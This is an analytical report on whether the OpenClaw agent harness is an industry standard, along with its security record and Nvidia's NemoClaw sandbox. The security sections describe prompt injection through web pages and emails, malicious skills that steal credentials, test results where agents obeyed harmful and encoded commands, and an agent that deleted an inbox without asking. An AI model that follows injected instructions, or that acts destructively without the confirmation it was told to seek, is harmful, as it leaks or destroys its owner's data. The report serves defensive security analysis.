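OpenClaw is not yet a standard like Linux, HTML or Kubernetes. Large companies have built products on it, but a business can run AI agents without it. Since June, Nvidia has also offered NemoClaw with other harnesses. Huang's advice is more convincing if an "OpenClaw strategy" means a plan for AI agents in general, which is how he rephrased it on stage.

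### Huang's argument from history

Huang based his advice about an OpenClaw strategy on timing. He said Linux, HTML and Kubernetes had each arrived just when a whole industry needed an open technology to build on, and that OpenClaw was now doing the same for agents. At a question-and-answer session the next day, reported by Fierce Network, he added that any company could branch off from OpenClaw's code and build its own agents on top, while Nvidia and others would keep improving the shared base, as programmers had done with Linux and Kubernetes for decades.

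Huang also predicted that every "software as a service" (SaaS) company would become an "agentic-as-a-service" company, which would rent out specialised agents as well as tools for people. Most business software is now SaaS, meaning that the customer pays a subscription and employees use a browser to reach a program running on the vendor's servers.

Some investors feared the opposite, that agents would bypass business software and leave its makers with little to sell. In response, Huang cited Synopsys and Cadence, which make chip-design software. The number of human engineers limits how many licences they can sell today. He argued that agents would use the same programs, because people need the results in files and databases they can check, so the vendors would sell far more licences. That is plausible, but it depends on whether vendors can charge for each agent as they do for each engineer.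 A customer that replaces five engineers with one agent might expect to pay for only one licence.

Some vendors are already moving in this direction. A July post by NVIDIA names Abridge, Amdocs and Box as companies putting specialised agents into their products. Demand is harder to predict. *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (Yeung, 2026) reports that customers pay for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on fewer than seven per cent of the company's roughly 450 million commercial seats.

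None of this requires OpenClaw, since a vendor can rent out agents that run on any harness. In the transcript hosted by NVIDIA, Huang follows the line about an OpenClaw strategy with "an agentic system strategy", as if the two were the same. Few chief executives in March 2026 would have disputed the need for an agentic system strategy. But the comparison with Linux only matters if companies need a plan for OpenClaw in particular.

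### What the earlier technologies standardised

Linux is a program that standardised the system calls other programs use to get files, memory and network connections. Before it spread, makers of large computers each sold their own version of Unix, an older operating system, and software written for one version often needed changes to run on another. Linux copied most of Unix's design and ran on almost any manufacturer's machines, so programmers had one free system to write for.

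HTML is a format, not a program. Its tags mark the headings, links and images on a page, and any browser that follows the specification can display the result. Huang paired it with HTTP, the rules browsers use to request pages from servers. Together they started the web, though Huang said they had started the internet, which is older.

Kubernetes is a program, like Linux, but engineers mostly deal with its configuration files. Google released it in 2014, when many companies had begun to package their software in containers and needed a way to run thousands of them. Engineers write a file that describes the result they want, such as five running copies of an online shop. Kubernetes keeps comparing the file with what is running and starts a new copy if one fails. The same file works, with some adjustments, on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Huang credited Kubernetes with making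 the "mobile cloud" possible, although smartphones and cloud computing both came years earlier.

Four conditions helped to make these technologies standards:

- **A stable interface.** Work that people did for the technology kept its value. Linus Torvalds refuses changes to the Linux kernel that break working programs, and today's browsers still display pages from the 1990s.
- **Neutral governance.** No single company could bend the technology to suit its own products. Google, for example, handed Kubernetes to a new foundation in 2015.
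- **Several independent suppliers.** Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical all sell support for Linux, and the big cloud companies compete to run Kubernetes for their customers.
- **A cost to leaving.** A company can replace Red Hat's Linux with Canonical's fairly cheaply. Giving up Linux altogether would mean replacing or rewriting much of its software.

Large companies took years to back Linux and Kubernetes. IBM announced its billion-dollar investment in Linux in 2000, nine years after the first release. Amazon announced a Kubernetes service in 2017, three years after Google published the code. Huang made his comparison when OpenClaw was less than four months old, which was too early to know whether it would become a common standard.

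He also chose three examples that succeeded. OpenStack, free software for running a cloud, launched in 2010 with backing from NASA and the hosting company Rackspace. IBM, HP and Cisco soon supported it too, but by 2017 HP and Cisco had shut down the public clouds they had built on it. Telephone companies still use OpenStack, but most businesses did not need an OpenStack strategy.

### Stability

OpenClaw does badly on the first condition. According to Rudolph, most releases before version 2.0 came out within a day or two of the previous one. Version 2.0 then changed installation, messaging, memory, skills, automations, plugins and security at once. Rudolph writes that the team also rebuilt the software's foundation because the work had outgrown it. A company with a plugin that processes invoices every night would have had to retest it repeatedly, or stay on an old version and miss the security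 fixes.

Rapid change is normal for a program less than a year old, and Linux changed constantly in its early years. The developers are evidently aware of the problem, since the documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) has a page on "guarded upgrades". But a company that chose OpenClaw in March expecting something as settled as Linux is now would have had to deal with frequent changes over the summer.

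The most stable interface in an OpenClaw setup comes from Anthropic, which published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. The maker of a calendar program can write one MCP server, and agents from many companies can then use the calendar. OpenClaw's October release added support for MCP Apps, an extension of the protocol, and Microsoft's agent Scout can also connect to MCP servers. MCP is probably the closest equivalent to HTML in the agent business so far, because competing products can all follow its specification.

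### Steinberger's job at OpenAI

The weak point in OpenClaw's neutrality is that Steinberger makes its technical decisions while working at OpenAI. According to OpenClaw's launch post, his team there, Claw Labs, works on "shared product improvements", and OpenAI supports the project's inference and has provided a tool for finding security flaws.

Linux flourished while Torvalds, who had the final say on the kernel, worked for the chip company Transmeta from 1997 to 2003. This is only a partial defence of OpenClaw, because Transmeta didn't sell a rival operating system, whereas OpenAI sells both models and agents. If a change to the way OpenClaw handles tool calls would help Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's, Steinberger would have to decide how urgent it was, and his employer would have an interest in his decision.

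There is no public evidence that steipete has favoured OpenAI in this way. When he announced the move, he wrote that OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him spend time on OpenClaw. He has since said that OpenAI hired him and not OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners. Other companies have to take this largely on trust. Kubernetes has an elected steering committee and limits how many seats one employer can hold, but the OpenClaw foundation's launch post announces no such rule.

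The foundation has started work on shared standards by setting up councils on agent identity, agent profiles, testing and use inside companies. It also works day to day with more than 30 organisations. If the councils agree on, for example, how an agent should prove whom it acts for, that agreement could outlast OpenClaw.

### Companies that build on OpenClaw

OpenClaw does best on the third condition, because companies that compete with one another have adopted it.

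Some of the earliest adopters of OpenClaw were in China. By mid-March 2026, Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, and the model developer Z.ai had announced services based on it. Other Chinese developers adapted it to work with DeepSeek's models and local messaging apps. Several local governments in technology and manufacturing centres promised measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, while the central government restricted its use in state agencies and banks. According to a video in Huang's keynote, hundreds of people queued in Shenzhen "for lobsters", a nickname for OpenClaw agents.

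Announcements and queues don't show how many people kept using these services. Tencent's later commitment is more convincing because it has required staff time. According to the foundation, Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers for security, stability and the skill registry ClawHub, and its security team reports vulnerabilities directly to the project.

Red Hat joined the foundation as a founding member in July and has its own OpenClaw team, which includes a core maintainer. The company made its name by selling a supported version of Linux to businesses, so it has seen an open-source project become a common standard before. But Red Hat says it wants to help turn OpenClaw from a powerful personal tool into something businesses can use in production, which implies that OpenClaw wasn't ready for that yet.

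Microsoft's reversal is the best-known case. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus. According to notes on the podcast Pivot to AI, which date the remark to March, Nadella said he couldn't release OpenClaw as a Microsoft product because it "would be considered Microsoft launching a virus". If that wording is right, he was talking about what Microsoft could safely release under its own name, and he may still have liked the idea of such an agent.

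GeekWire reported that by 1 May more than 3,000 people at Microsoft were using an agent called ClawPilot every day, up from 100 a week earlier. ClawPilot was part of Project Lobster, an effort to bring OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. Omar Shahine, the vice president in charge, had started by using OpenClaw at home to draft emails and look up concert tickets. He wanted office workers to have an assistant that sorts their inboxes while they are in meetings and follows up on tasks without being prompted.

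It is unclear how much OpenClaw code ClawPilot contained. GeekWire describes it as based on OpenClaw, but a history by Microsoft describes a desktop agent "inspired by OpenClaw". The engineer Jakob Werner was developing that agent at the same time as Shahine's project. According to 404 Media, ClawPilot became Scout, which Microsoft announced on 2 June. Microsoft says that OpenClaw technology powers Scout. It is also contributing code to OpenClaw that lets organisations check whether their installation meets their own security rules.

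By autumn, Microsoft's customers could easily have missed OpenClaw's part in this. Yeung reports that Microsoft renamed Scout "Autopilot" and made it part of Copilot. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) reports that Microsoft called Copilot the new operating system for work at its Ignite conference in November. It mentions OpenClaw only in passing, among products that people tend to see as tools for individuals.

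A hidden component can still be a standard. Most owners of Android phones don't know they are using Linux. But Microsoft supplies the parts of Autopilot that matter most to a company's IT department, including the agent's identity, access rights and data protection rules. Microsoft could probably replace the OpenClaw code underneath without most customers noticing, while Google would find it very hard to remove Linux from Android. Microsoft also sells Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's technology, so it isn't relying only on OpenClaw.

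### Rival harnesses

A company that wants to leave OpenClaw has plenty of alternatives, and switching is fairly easy. It can keep its agent's skills and models, and its calendar and email stay where they are. It would still have to set up permissions and chat connections again and retest the agent's regular jobs.

The closest rival is Hermes Agent from Nous Research, which gained stars faster than OpenClaw over the summer. It records what worked and turns successful routines into reusable skills. OpenClaw's developers evidently take it seriously, since their documentation has a page comparing the two programs. NanoClaw is a smaller program designed to run agents in containers. Franzen suggested it might suit organisations that want tighter limits than OpenClaw 2.0 provides.

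LangChain, the company behind Deep Agents, already made tools for building agents. The version that Nvidia supports, Deep Agents Code, is for programming, whereas OpenClaw handles personal tasks such as arranging a dinner. According to Nvidia, Deep Agents Code inspects a codebase, changes several files, runs the tests and returns the result for a programmer to review. LangChain is also large by one measure, since Nvidia says LangChain's software is downloaded more than 200 million times a month. At the rate of its record week, OpenClaw would be downloaded about 20 million times a month. Automatic downloads inflate both counts, so the gap in actual users could be much smaller, or OpenClaw could even have more.

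The AI companies also make their own agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. Google has Gemini Spark, which Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) describes as very similar to Scout, except that Scout uses OpenClaw. These companies can design the model and the harness together and sell both in one subscription. Linux faced similar competition from Windows. It did well on servers but never won many desktop users. OpenClaw could likewise remain popular with people who want to choose their own model, while most others use whatever agent comes with their subscription.

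### The Deep Agents benchmark

In July 2026, Nvidia announced that its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, running in the Deep Agents harness, had matched the best closed models on business tasks at a tenth of the cost. LangChain, which partners with Nvidia to develop open models, ran the test and made both the harness and the benchmark.

*Tuning the harness, not the model* (Hollon and Tangedipalli, 2026) describes how LangChain changed only the software around Nemotron: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the code that runs before and after each call. The team ran tests, read the records of failed attempts, made one change at a time and ran the tests again. It kept a change only if the improvement appeared in repeated runs and nothing else got worse. The tests covered working with files, using tools, finding information, holding long conversations and summarising.

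Moving a warning was enough to fix one of Nemotron's failures. Deep Agents gives the model long files one page at a time. When a test required something near the end of a file, Nemotron read the first page and answered as if it were the whole file. LangChain added a warning to the tool's description that a full page probably meant there was more to come, but this made no difference. When LangChain put the same words next to the text of the page, the model kept reading.

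The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect, and the cost of running the whole set of tests once.

| Model in Deep Agents | Typical score | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, before tuning | 0.80 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, after tuning | 0.84 | 0.86 | $4.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.87 | $43.48 |

The claim that the models are equally good is based on each model's best run. In a typical run, Anthropic's closed model, Opus, was still slightly ahead. The saving is large even so. Hollon and Tangedipalli put it at three to ten times, depending on how the provider runs the model and whether it can reuse earlier work.

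LangChain also tuned the harness on the same tests it used for the final score. The team tried to avoid changes that would help only on the benchmark, and rejected one because it depended on a phrase from a single test. But the team doesn't mention holding back any tests for a final check, so Nemotron's gain might be smaller on a company's own tasks.

An NVIDIA tutorial reports lower scores on what appears to be the same benchmark. Nemotron passed an average of 94 out of 127 tests (about 74 per cent) at first, and 96 (about 76 per cent) after the fix for long files. The companies may have used different versions of the tests or combined the results differently. With the fix, the model passed all three tests that required it to keep reading a long file, all of which it had failed before.

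OpenClaw wasn't in the comparison, so the result can't show whether Deep Agents is the better harness. It is more useful as evidence of how much performance depends on fitting the harness to the model. Nemotron scored 0.80 before the harness was adjusted for it and gained about 0.04 from tuning. Other models may depend more on the fit. LangChain had earlier raised an OpenAI coding model's score on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. A company that moves its agents to a new harness should therefore expect some loss of quality until it has adjusted the setup.

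Much of that adjustment can be automated. In Nvidia's tutorial, an AI agent reads the failures, edits the harness's settings and reruns the tests. Nvidia says the same method would work with other harnesses. It would require a good set of tests, settings that a program can edit and a strong model to suggest the changes.

### Why NemoClaw now supports three harnesses

Nvidia introduced NemoClaw in March as software for OpenClaw. It published instructions for using NemoClaw with Hermes Agent on 2 June, and LangChain (2026) announced a version for Deep Agents on 8 July. By the end of October, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) listed OpenClaw as one of three supported harnesses. Whichever one a developer picks, Nvidia supplies much the same Nemotron models, access controls and tool for monitoring the agent.

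Nvidia seems to treat harnesses as interchangeable. It has trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to perform consistently in several leading harnesses, which would be wasted effort if it expected one of them to win. Huang's language has changed too. In his statement for the July launch, he said companies could build custom agents from an open model, "a LangChain harness", Nvidia's runtime and their own data, but he didn't mention OpenClaw. A statement for a LangChain product would naturally praise LangChain, but it is hard to imagine him leaving Linux out of a similar list for servers.

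A reading more favourable to Huang is that OpenClaw opened up a category that other programs now share, and there is good evidence for it. Microsoft had nothing quite like Scout before OpenClaw, and the foundation says Nadella introduced Scout as the first of a line of "enterprise grade Claws". Nvidia's word for such agents, "claw", also comes from OpenClaw's name. But this reading fits Hermes Agent and NanoClaw much better than Deep Agents, a coding tool that belongs to a line of software older than OpenClaw. OpenClaw popularised the personal assistant that runs all day and answers in a chat app, but coding agents were already doing well without it.

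Both readings are probably right, and they lead to the same advice. OpenClaw's position in 2026 looks less like HTML's than like that of Netscape Navigator, the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. Netscape introduced millions of people to the web and had rivals within a few years. Companies needed a plan for the web, but those that built their sites to work only in Netscape soon had to rebuild them.

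A company can follow Huang's advice without taking that risk if it puts most of its effort into things it could move to another harness. LangChain makes a similar point, listing agents' memory, workflows, records of past runs and test data as worth owning. For instance, a set of 200 real customer requests with correct answers would be as useful for testing Hermes Agent as for testing OpenClaw.

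## The security problem Huang conceded

Huang was right about the danger. Security companies had been warning about OpenClaw for weeks before his speech, and in a test published in April, OpenClaw and five products built on it carried out many harmful instructions. The maintainers have since fixed many flaws, but a new installation in autumn 2026 still ran commands on the owner's computer without asking. Huang described this as a problem for corporate networks, but people who run OpenClaw at home face the same risks and usually have nobody to set it up safely.

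### Three capabilities in one program

The "one catch" in Huang's speech was that the same agent can access sensitive information, execute code and communicate externally. In the transcript hosted by NVIDIA, he gives employee, supply-chain and financial records as examples of what an agent could read and send out.

A company could accept most of these capabilities separately, but an agent that can both read confidential files and email outsiders could send the salary list to a stranger in a single bad step. Without outside contact, the agent might embarrass people in the office, and without access to confidential files, it would have little to leak.

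Code execution makes that step harder to prevent, because the agent can then do things nobody gave it a tool for. If the company removed the email tool, the agent could still write a few lines of code to upload the file to a website. It could also delete files or install software that keeps running after the task ends.

Huang's list resembles the "lethal trifecta" that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2025. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* defines the trifecta as access to private data, the ability to communicate externally and access to untrusted content. Untrusted content is anything written by someone the user has no reason to trust, such as a web page or an email from a stranger. Huang's list has code execution in place of untrusted content.

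Huang's version leaves out why an agent would do something harmful. Companies already let employees read files, run programs and send email. An agent is different because a stranger's text can change what it does. Willison's version includes this, and it also covers agents that can't execute code. An agent that can only read an inbox and send messages could still give away its owner's private correspondence.

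In the announcement of OpenClaw 2.0, for example, Rudolph suggests having a claw watch the family inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when homework is due. This workflow, which he presents as simple, has all three parts of the trifecta: the inbox is private, anyone can email it, and the agent can send messages. It would look fairly safe by Huang's list because it requires no code execution. A parent could reduce the risk a lot by letting the agent message only the parent's own account.

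Willison's list covers theft, so it omits damage that involves no leak. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent mass-deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. There was no attacker, and nothing had to leave her account. A fuller list would combine the two versions and add the ability to change or delete things, with or without code.

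### How attackers reach an agent

**Prompt injection** is an attack that places instructions in content an AI model processes, such as a web page or an email. The model receives this content and the user's request as parts of the same text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences are instructions to follow. For example, an agent looking for a restaurant might open a page with a hidden line asking AI assistants for the user's contacts, and the model may treat this as part of its task. Developers train models to resist such text, often successfully, but an attacker who sends thousands of emails needs only one to work.

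**Malicious skills** are simpler, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. Tenable reports that the security company Koi identified a few hundred malicious skills on ClawHub. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, some posed as trading bots or financial assistants and came with extensive documentation. Users who followed their instructions installed the malware themselves, believing it was a necessary tool, and it stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials.

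Attackers can also act through the agent. Cisco tested a third-party skill and found that it made OpenClaw send data to an outside server without the user's knowledge. Reading a skill before installing it would help, but few people are likely to read every file.

**Stored credentials** make a successful attack more valuable. OpenClaw needs a password or access token for each service it uses, so one computer may hold the credentials for the owner's email, chat accounts and model provider. A threat analysis published by the Cloud Security Alliance before version 2.0 found that OpenClaw kept these in unencrypted files. Anyone who could read the files could take over the accounts.

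**Exposed installations** let an attacker bypass the agent. Owners manage OpenClaw through a web page that only they should be able to open, but Tenable reports that many had accidentally put it on the public internet without a password. According to Krebs on Security, Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned that outsiders could then read the program's complete configuration file, including every credential the agent used. People make the same mistake with databases and security cameras, but it is more damaging here because the agent has access to so much else.

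### A test of six agents

The most detailed measurements come from a team at Xidian University and the telephone company China Unicom. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) covers OpenClaw and five Chinese products based on it. The team wrote 205 test cases and measured how often the attacks succeeded. The cases fall into 13 categories that follow the usual course of a break-in, from gathering information about a target to stealing or destroying data.

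MaxClaw, from the AI company MiniMax, had the lowest overall rate at 16 per cent. OpenClaw followed at 19 per cent, then ArkClaw at 30, KimiClaw at 41 and AutoClaw at just under 50. Tencent's QClaw had the highest rate at 55 per cent.

The products didn't all use the same language model, so this ranking mixes the effects of model and harness. OpenClaw's 19 per cent was with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4. But the team also ran OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model behind KimiClaw, so we can change the model or the harness while keeping the other the same. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

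| Aim of the attack | Test cases | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking around the computer and network | 43 | 26 | 26 | 34 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spreading to other computers | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All other aims | 121 | 13 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

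Changing the model in OpenClaw added ten successful attacks, and moving the same model to KimiClaw added another 34. The harness therefore mattered more than the model in this comparison. Wang and colleagues think KimiClaw did worse because it coordinates tools more deeply, continues through more steps and is more permissive. But no data left KimiClaw in any of the 15 tests for data leaks.

QClaw's results are the most worrying because it gave up credentials in 12 of 14 tests and sent data out in 12 of 15, even though the team describes it as having a Tencent security sandbox. A sandbox can keep an agent away from certain files, but it doesn't make the agent refuse bad requests about the files it can still reach.

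The overall rates exaggerate the danger in one respect, because many of the 43 cases of looking around involve commands that an owner might have good reason to give, such as listing folders or network connections. Without them, OpenClaw's rate falls to 9 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini and 15 per cent with Kimi K2.5. The remaining successes include serious ones, such as deleting files and leaving a way to log in later without a password.

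Most of the test cases also appear to be direct instructions to the agent, so they measure whether it obeys a harmful order better than whether it follows instructions hidden in a web page. Hidden instructions are the likelier danger for someone whose agent takes orders only from them. OpenClaw handled disguised orders badly. In some cases the model decoded an encoded command and planned to run it, which suggests that a filter for forbidden words, like the one on KimiClaw's website, would offer little protection.

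### The problems users report

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), all at York University in Canada, looked for the security problems people run into at home or at work, which laboratory tests can't show. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* they searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might describe a security concern, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

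They matched the reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 instances. A single report could describe several. Access control failures made up 35 per cent. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18 per cent and injection for 17 per cent. Uncontrolled use of resources made up only 3.5 per cent, but it could be expensive. One agent got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

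Prompt injection could be underrepresented in these figures, because people notice a message they didn't write, but a successful injection may leave no visible trace. The researchers also didn't check whether each reported weakness could be exploited, so the figures reflect users' and developers' worries more than how often attacks succeed. The 162 posts are well under one per cent of the total, perhaps because few users had security problems or because few were looking for them.

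Replies to the Reddit posts contained 543 practical suggestions, which Akhond and colleagues sorted into seven groups.

| Defence | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | 27% | Give the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes |
| Isolating the agent | 17% | Run it in a container or a virtual machine |
| Monitoring | 14% | Record its actions so that someone can check them later |
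| Checking skills and plugins | 12% | Write skills instead of installing a stranger's |
| Protecting credentials | 10% | Keep real passwords out of experiments |
| Human approval | 10% | Make the agent ask before it changes anything |
| Restricting the network | 10% | Keep the Gateway off the public internet |

Users seem to have concluded that the model will sometimes follow a bad instruction and that the software around it should limit the damage, since none of these defences depends mainly on the model refusing. This approach is sound, and it is also the idea behind NemoClaw. But nearly all of these defences require the owner to set something up, and approval works only if the owner reads each request before agreeing.

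### Warnings and restrictions

Outside experts harshly criticized OpenClaw's security from the start. In January, Cisco's security group Talos called it "groundbreaking" but also "an absolute nightmare", SecurityWeek reported. Sophos called it an interesting research project that people could run safely only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. Without that access, an agent would be unable to do most of what people want from a personal assistant, such as sorting their email.

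The Chinese government acted on similar concerns in March, shortly before Huang's speech, when it warned state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The warning doesn't necessarily conflict with local governments' support for OpenClaw businesses, because a government can want the industry to grow and still keep an immature program away from bank records.

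Some of these warnings came from Sophos, Kaspersky, Tenable and Cisco, which all sell security products and benefit when customers worry about a new threat. But the university researchers don't have that incentive, and OpenClaw's own documentation supports much of the criticism.

### The maintainers' answer

OpenClaw's maintainers don't accept that its open defaults are a flaw. In the documentation, they call running commands on the owner's machine without approval prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw is built for one trusted person, who would soon tire of approving every command. The maintainers offer approval prompts to help that person stay in control, not to protect hostile users from one another.

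This is a reasonable answer to the worry that another user might misuse the agent, but a weaker one to prompt injection, because a trustworthy owner's agent may still read untrustworthy emails.

The maintainers have been quick to fix specific flaws. An audit in late January found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical, according to Kaspersky. Around the same time, the security company Depthfirst found a flaw that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. SecurityWeek reports that OpenClaw issued a fix on 29 January, three days before Depthfirst made the flaw public. Researchers soon found that the fix was incomplete and an attacker could still bypass the Docker sandbox.

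New flaws kept turning up. OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), a vulnerability record from July, describes one in which a settings file inside a project folder could replace the owner's credentials for a model provider. If someone downloaded a stranger's project, their agent might then use an account the stranger controlled. Version 2026.5.28 fixed this in May, and OpenClaw now ignores provider credentials in such files.

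Version 2.0 made broader changes. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the exact request and command the owner saw, and OpenClaw checks a script again before running it in case someone has altered it. Users can restrict a conversation to reading only. Protected credentials can also reach supported services without appearing in the text the model reads, which matters because Wang and colleagues had found OpenClaw printing a private key in full in its reply.

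The default settings now protect against the exposed control pages too. According to OpenClaw's page on its trust boundary, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes this, and it won't open to a network without a working login. The sandbox is still off by default.

Credentials on disk remain a weak point. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that anything in the program's main folder may contain secrets or private data, and recommends encrypting the whole disk. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't stop the agent, or malware running under the same account, from reading files while the computer is in use. OpenClaw acknowledges in its documentation on protected credentials that the agent can still open any unencrypted copy left somewhere it can read.

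Some of 2.0's new features need similar caution. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* points out that the program stores part of a conversation unencrypted in the browser's files so it can start faster. Incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript, but the model provider still receives every message. Teams can now share sessions, but the developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

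### Personal agents without a security team

Huang called OpenClaw the operating system for personal AI, yet his warning and his remedy were both about companies. A company can put the agent on a separate machine, give it restricted accounts and pay someone to read the logs. If the agent leaks a customer list, the company may at least find out. Someone using OpenClaw at home probably runs it on the same computer they use for banking and for storing family photographs and tax returns.

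Home users can get good protection if they know what to ask for. OpenClaw has one command that shows which restrictions are in force and another that checks for unsafe settings. For agents shared within a company, it recommends a dedicated machine or user account with a separate browser, and no signing in to personal accounts there. That advice would also suit a careful person at home, but a personal agent is useful largely because it has access to personal accounts. In the school example, the parent could give the agent its own mailbox and have the school's emails forwarded there, so that it wouldn't have access to the rest of the family's correspondence.

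Few parents are likely to do this unprompted. Version 2.0 made installation easier by using the AI subscriptions and keys already on a person's computer, which should bring in people with less technical knowledge. The default settings matter most for these users because they are the least likely to change them. In February, the researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Goldman (2026) that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw. The program has improved a great deal since then, but his advice still seems right for anyone who would give it access to their main email account and keep the default settings.

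OpenClaw does not yet turn on its sandbox by default. Windows, which Huang compares it to, once had a similar problem. Windows XP came with a firewall in 2001, but it was usually off, and many home users did not know they had it. Microsoft turned it on by default in 2004, after worms had spread through millions of PCs.

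## How NemoClaw confines an agent, and how well it holds

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that limits which files the agent can open, which internet addresses it can contact and which language model it can use. These limits still apply when a stranger's text has misled the model, so they protect the owner far better than telling the model to behave safely would. But they can't stop an agent from misusing access that its owner gave it, and there is little public evidence from outside Nvidia of how well they work. Huang said NemoClaw made OpenClaw "enterprise ready", but Nvidia released it as an early preview and warned people not to use it in production.

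### What the package contains

A single command installs NemoClaw by downloading and running a script from Nvidia's website. A setup program then asks the owner to choose an agent (OpenClaw is the default), a model and a level of access. According to Nvidia's documentation, the installer also tries to send the company anonymous reports on completed operations unless the owner has turned this off beforehand.

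Most of the parts that do the confining belong to OpenShell, the runtime inside the package:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| NemoClaw's installer and blueprint | Set up the other parts, following a recipe with a version number |
| OpenShell sandbox | Holds OpenClaw and every tool it runs |
| OpenShell gateway | Creates and stops sandboxes and checks who may control them (it has nothing to do with OpenClaw's Gateway) |
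| Policy engine | Enforces the owner's rules on files, network connections and processes |
| Privacy router | Passes the agent's requests to a language model, on the owner's computer or in the cloud |
| Language model | Nvidia's own Nemotron, or a model from another company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |

OpenClaw's own optional sandbox confines only the agent's commands. NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw inside OpenShell's sandbox, so the limits also cover faults in OpenClaw's code. OpenShell also manages the credentials.

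NVIDIA's *Quickstart* lists a minimum of four virtual processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space, and recommends twice as much memory and disk. Many laptops meet these requirements, but running the language model on the same machine takes much more memory. One Nemotron model that the setup program suggests has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, they fill 15 GB. An owner with the minimum hardware will therefore need a much smaller model or one in the cloud.

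NemoClaw and OpenShell both use the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the third-party guide *NemoClaw* and Blockchain News. The licence is permissive, like OpenClaw's MIT licence, and the code is public, so security researchers can read how OpenShell enforces its rules.

It is less clear how finished NemoClaw is. The *Quickstart* called it alpha software and warned that its behaviour could change between releases. Nvidia's readme still described it as "not production-ready" at the end of May. By October, the documentation's introduction no longer had such a warning, but it didn't call NemoClaw production-ready either. Nvidia has been clearer about OpenShell. *The Least Worried Man in AI Has a Plan* (Wright, 2026) reports that it became generally available on 28 September. The runtime seems to be more mature than the package around it, and a company that wants to put customer records in NemoClaw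 should probably ask Nvidia whether the March warning still applies.

### A sample policy

The owner's rules are in a text file, with sections for files, network connections and processes. According to NVIDIA, this file contains every permission the sandbox has, with no hidden defaults. A compliance officer can review it without knowing how containers work, and can compare it with last month's version to see what changed.

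A policy for the agent that arranged dinner with Maria, together with the choice of model, might come to this in plain words:

- **Files:** The agent may read and change files in its own workspace. It may read the system files that its programs need. It may open nothing else.
- **Network:** OpenClaw may contact WhatsApp. The calendar tool may contact the calendar service, and the search tool may contact one search service.
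- **Processes:** Everything runs as an ordinary user who can't gain administrator rights.
- **Model:** All requests go to the Nemotron model on this computer.
- **Anything else:** OpenShell refuses it. If the agent wanted to reach a new internet address, OpenShell asks the owner.

The Linux kernel enforces much of this. OpenShell uses a kernel feature called Landlock to restrict file access and another called seccomp to block dangerous system calls. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell fixes the file rules when it creates the sandbox, but the owner can change the network rules while the agent is running. The owner can therefore approve a new website quickly, but has to create a new sandbox to give the agent access to another folder.

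### The dinner request inside the sandbox

Suppose the owner has set up this policy and sends the same WhatsApp message as before, asking for a free evening next week and three restaurants.

The message reaches OpenClaw's Gateway, which now runs inside the sandbox. The owner chose WhatsApp during setup, so NemoClaw updated the network rules to include the addresses that WhatsApp needs. The owner can also limit the channel to approved accounts, so that a stranger who finds the number can't give the agent orders.

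OpenClaw then assembles the context. It can read its notes about Maria because they are in the workspace. If a badly written skill also tells it to look in the owner's tax folder, the file rules block the attempt, whatever its purpose. OpenShell doesn't ask the owner for permission, because those rules can't change while the sandbox is running.

The context goes through the privacy router, which removes any credentials the agent attached to the request, adds the real ones and forwards the request to the model the owner chose. The agent never has the real key to the model service, so it can't leak the key. Under the sample policy, the request goes to Nemotron on the same computer, and the text stays there.

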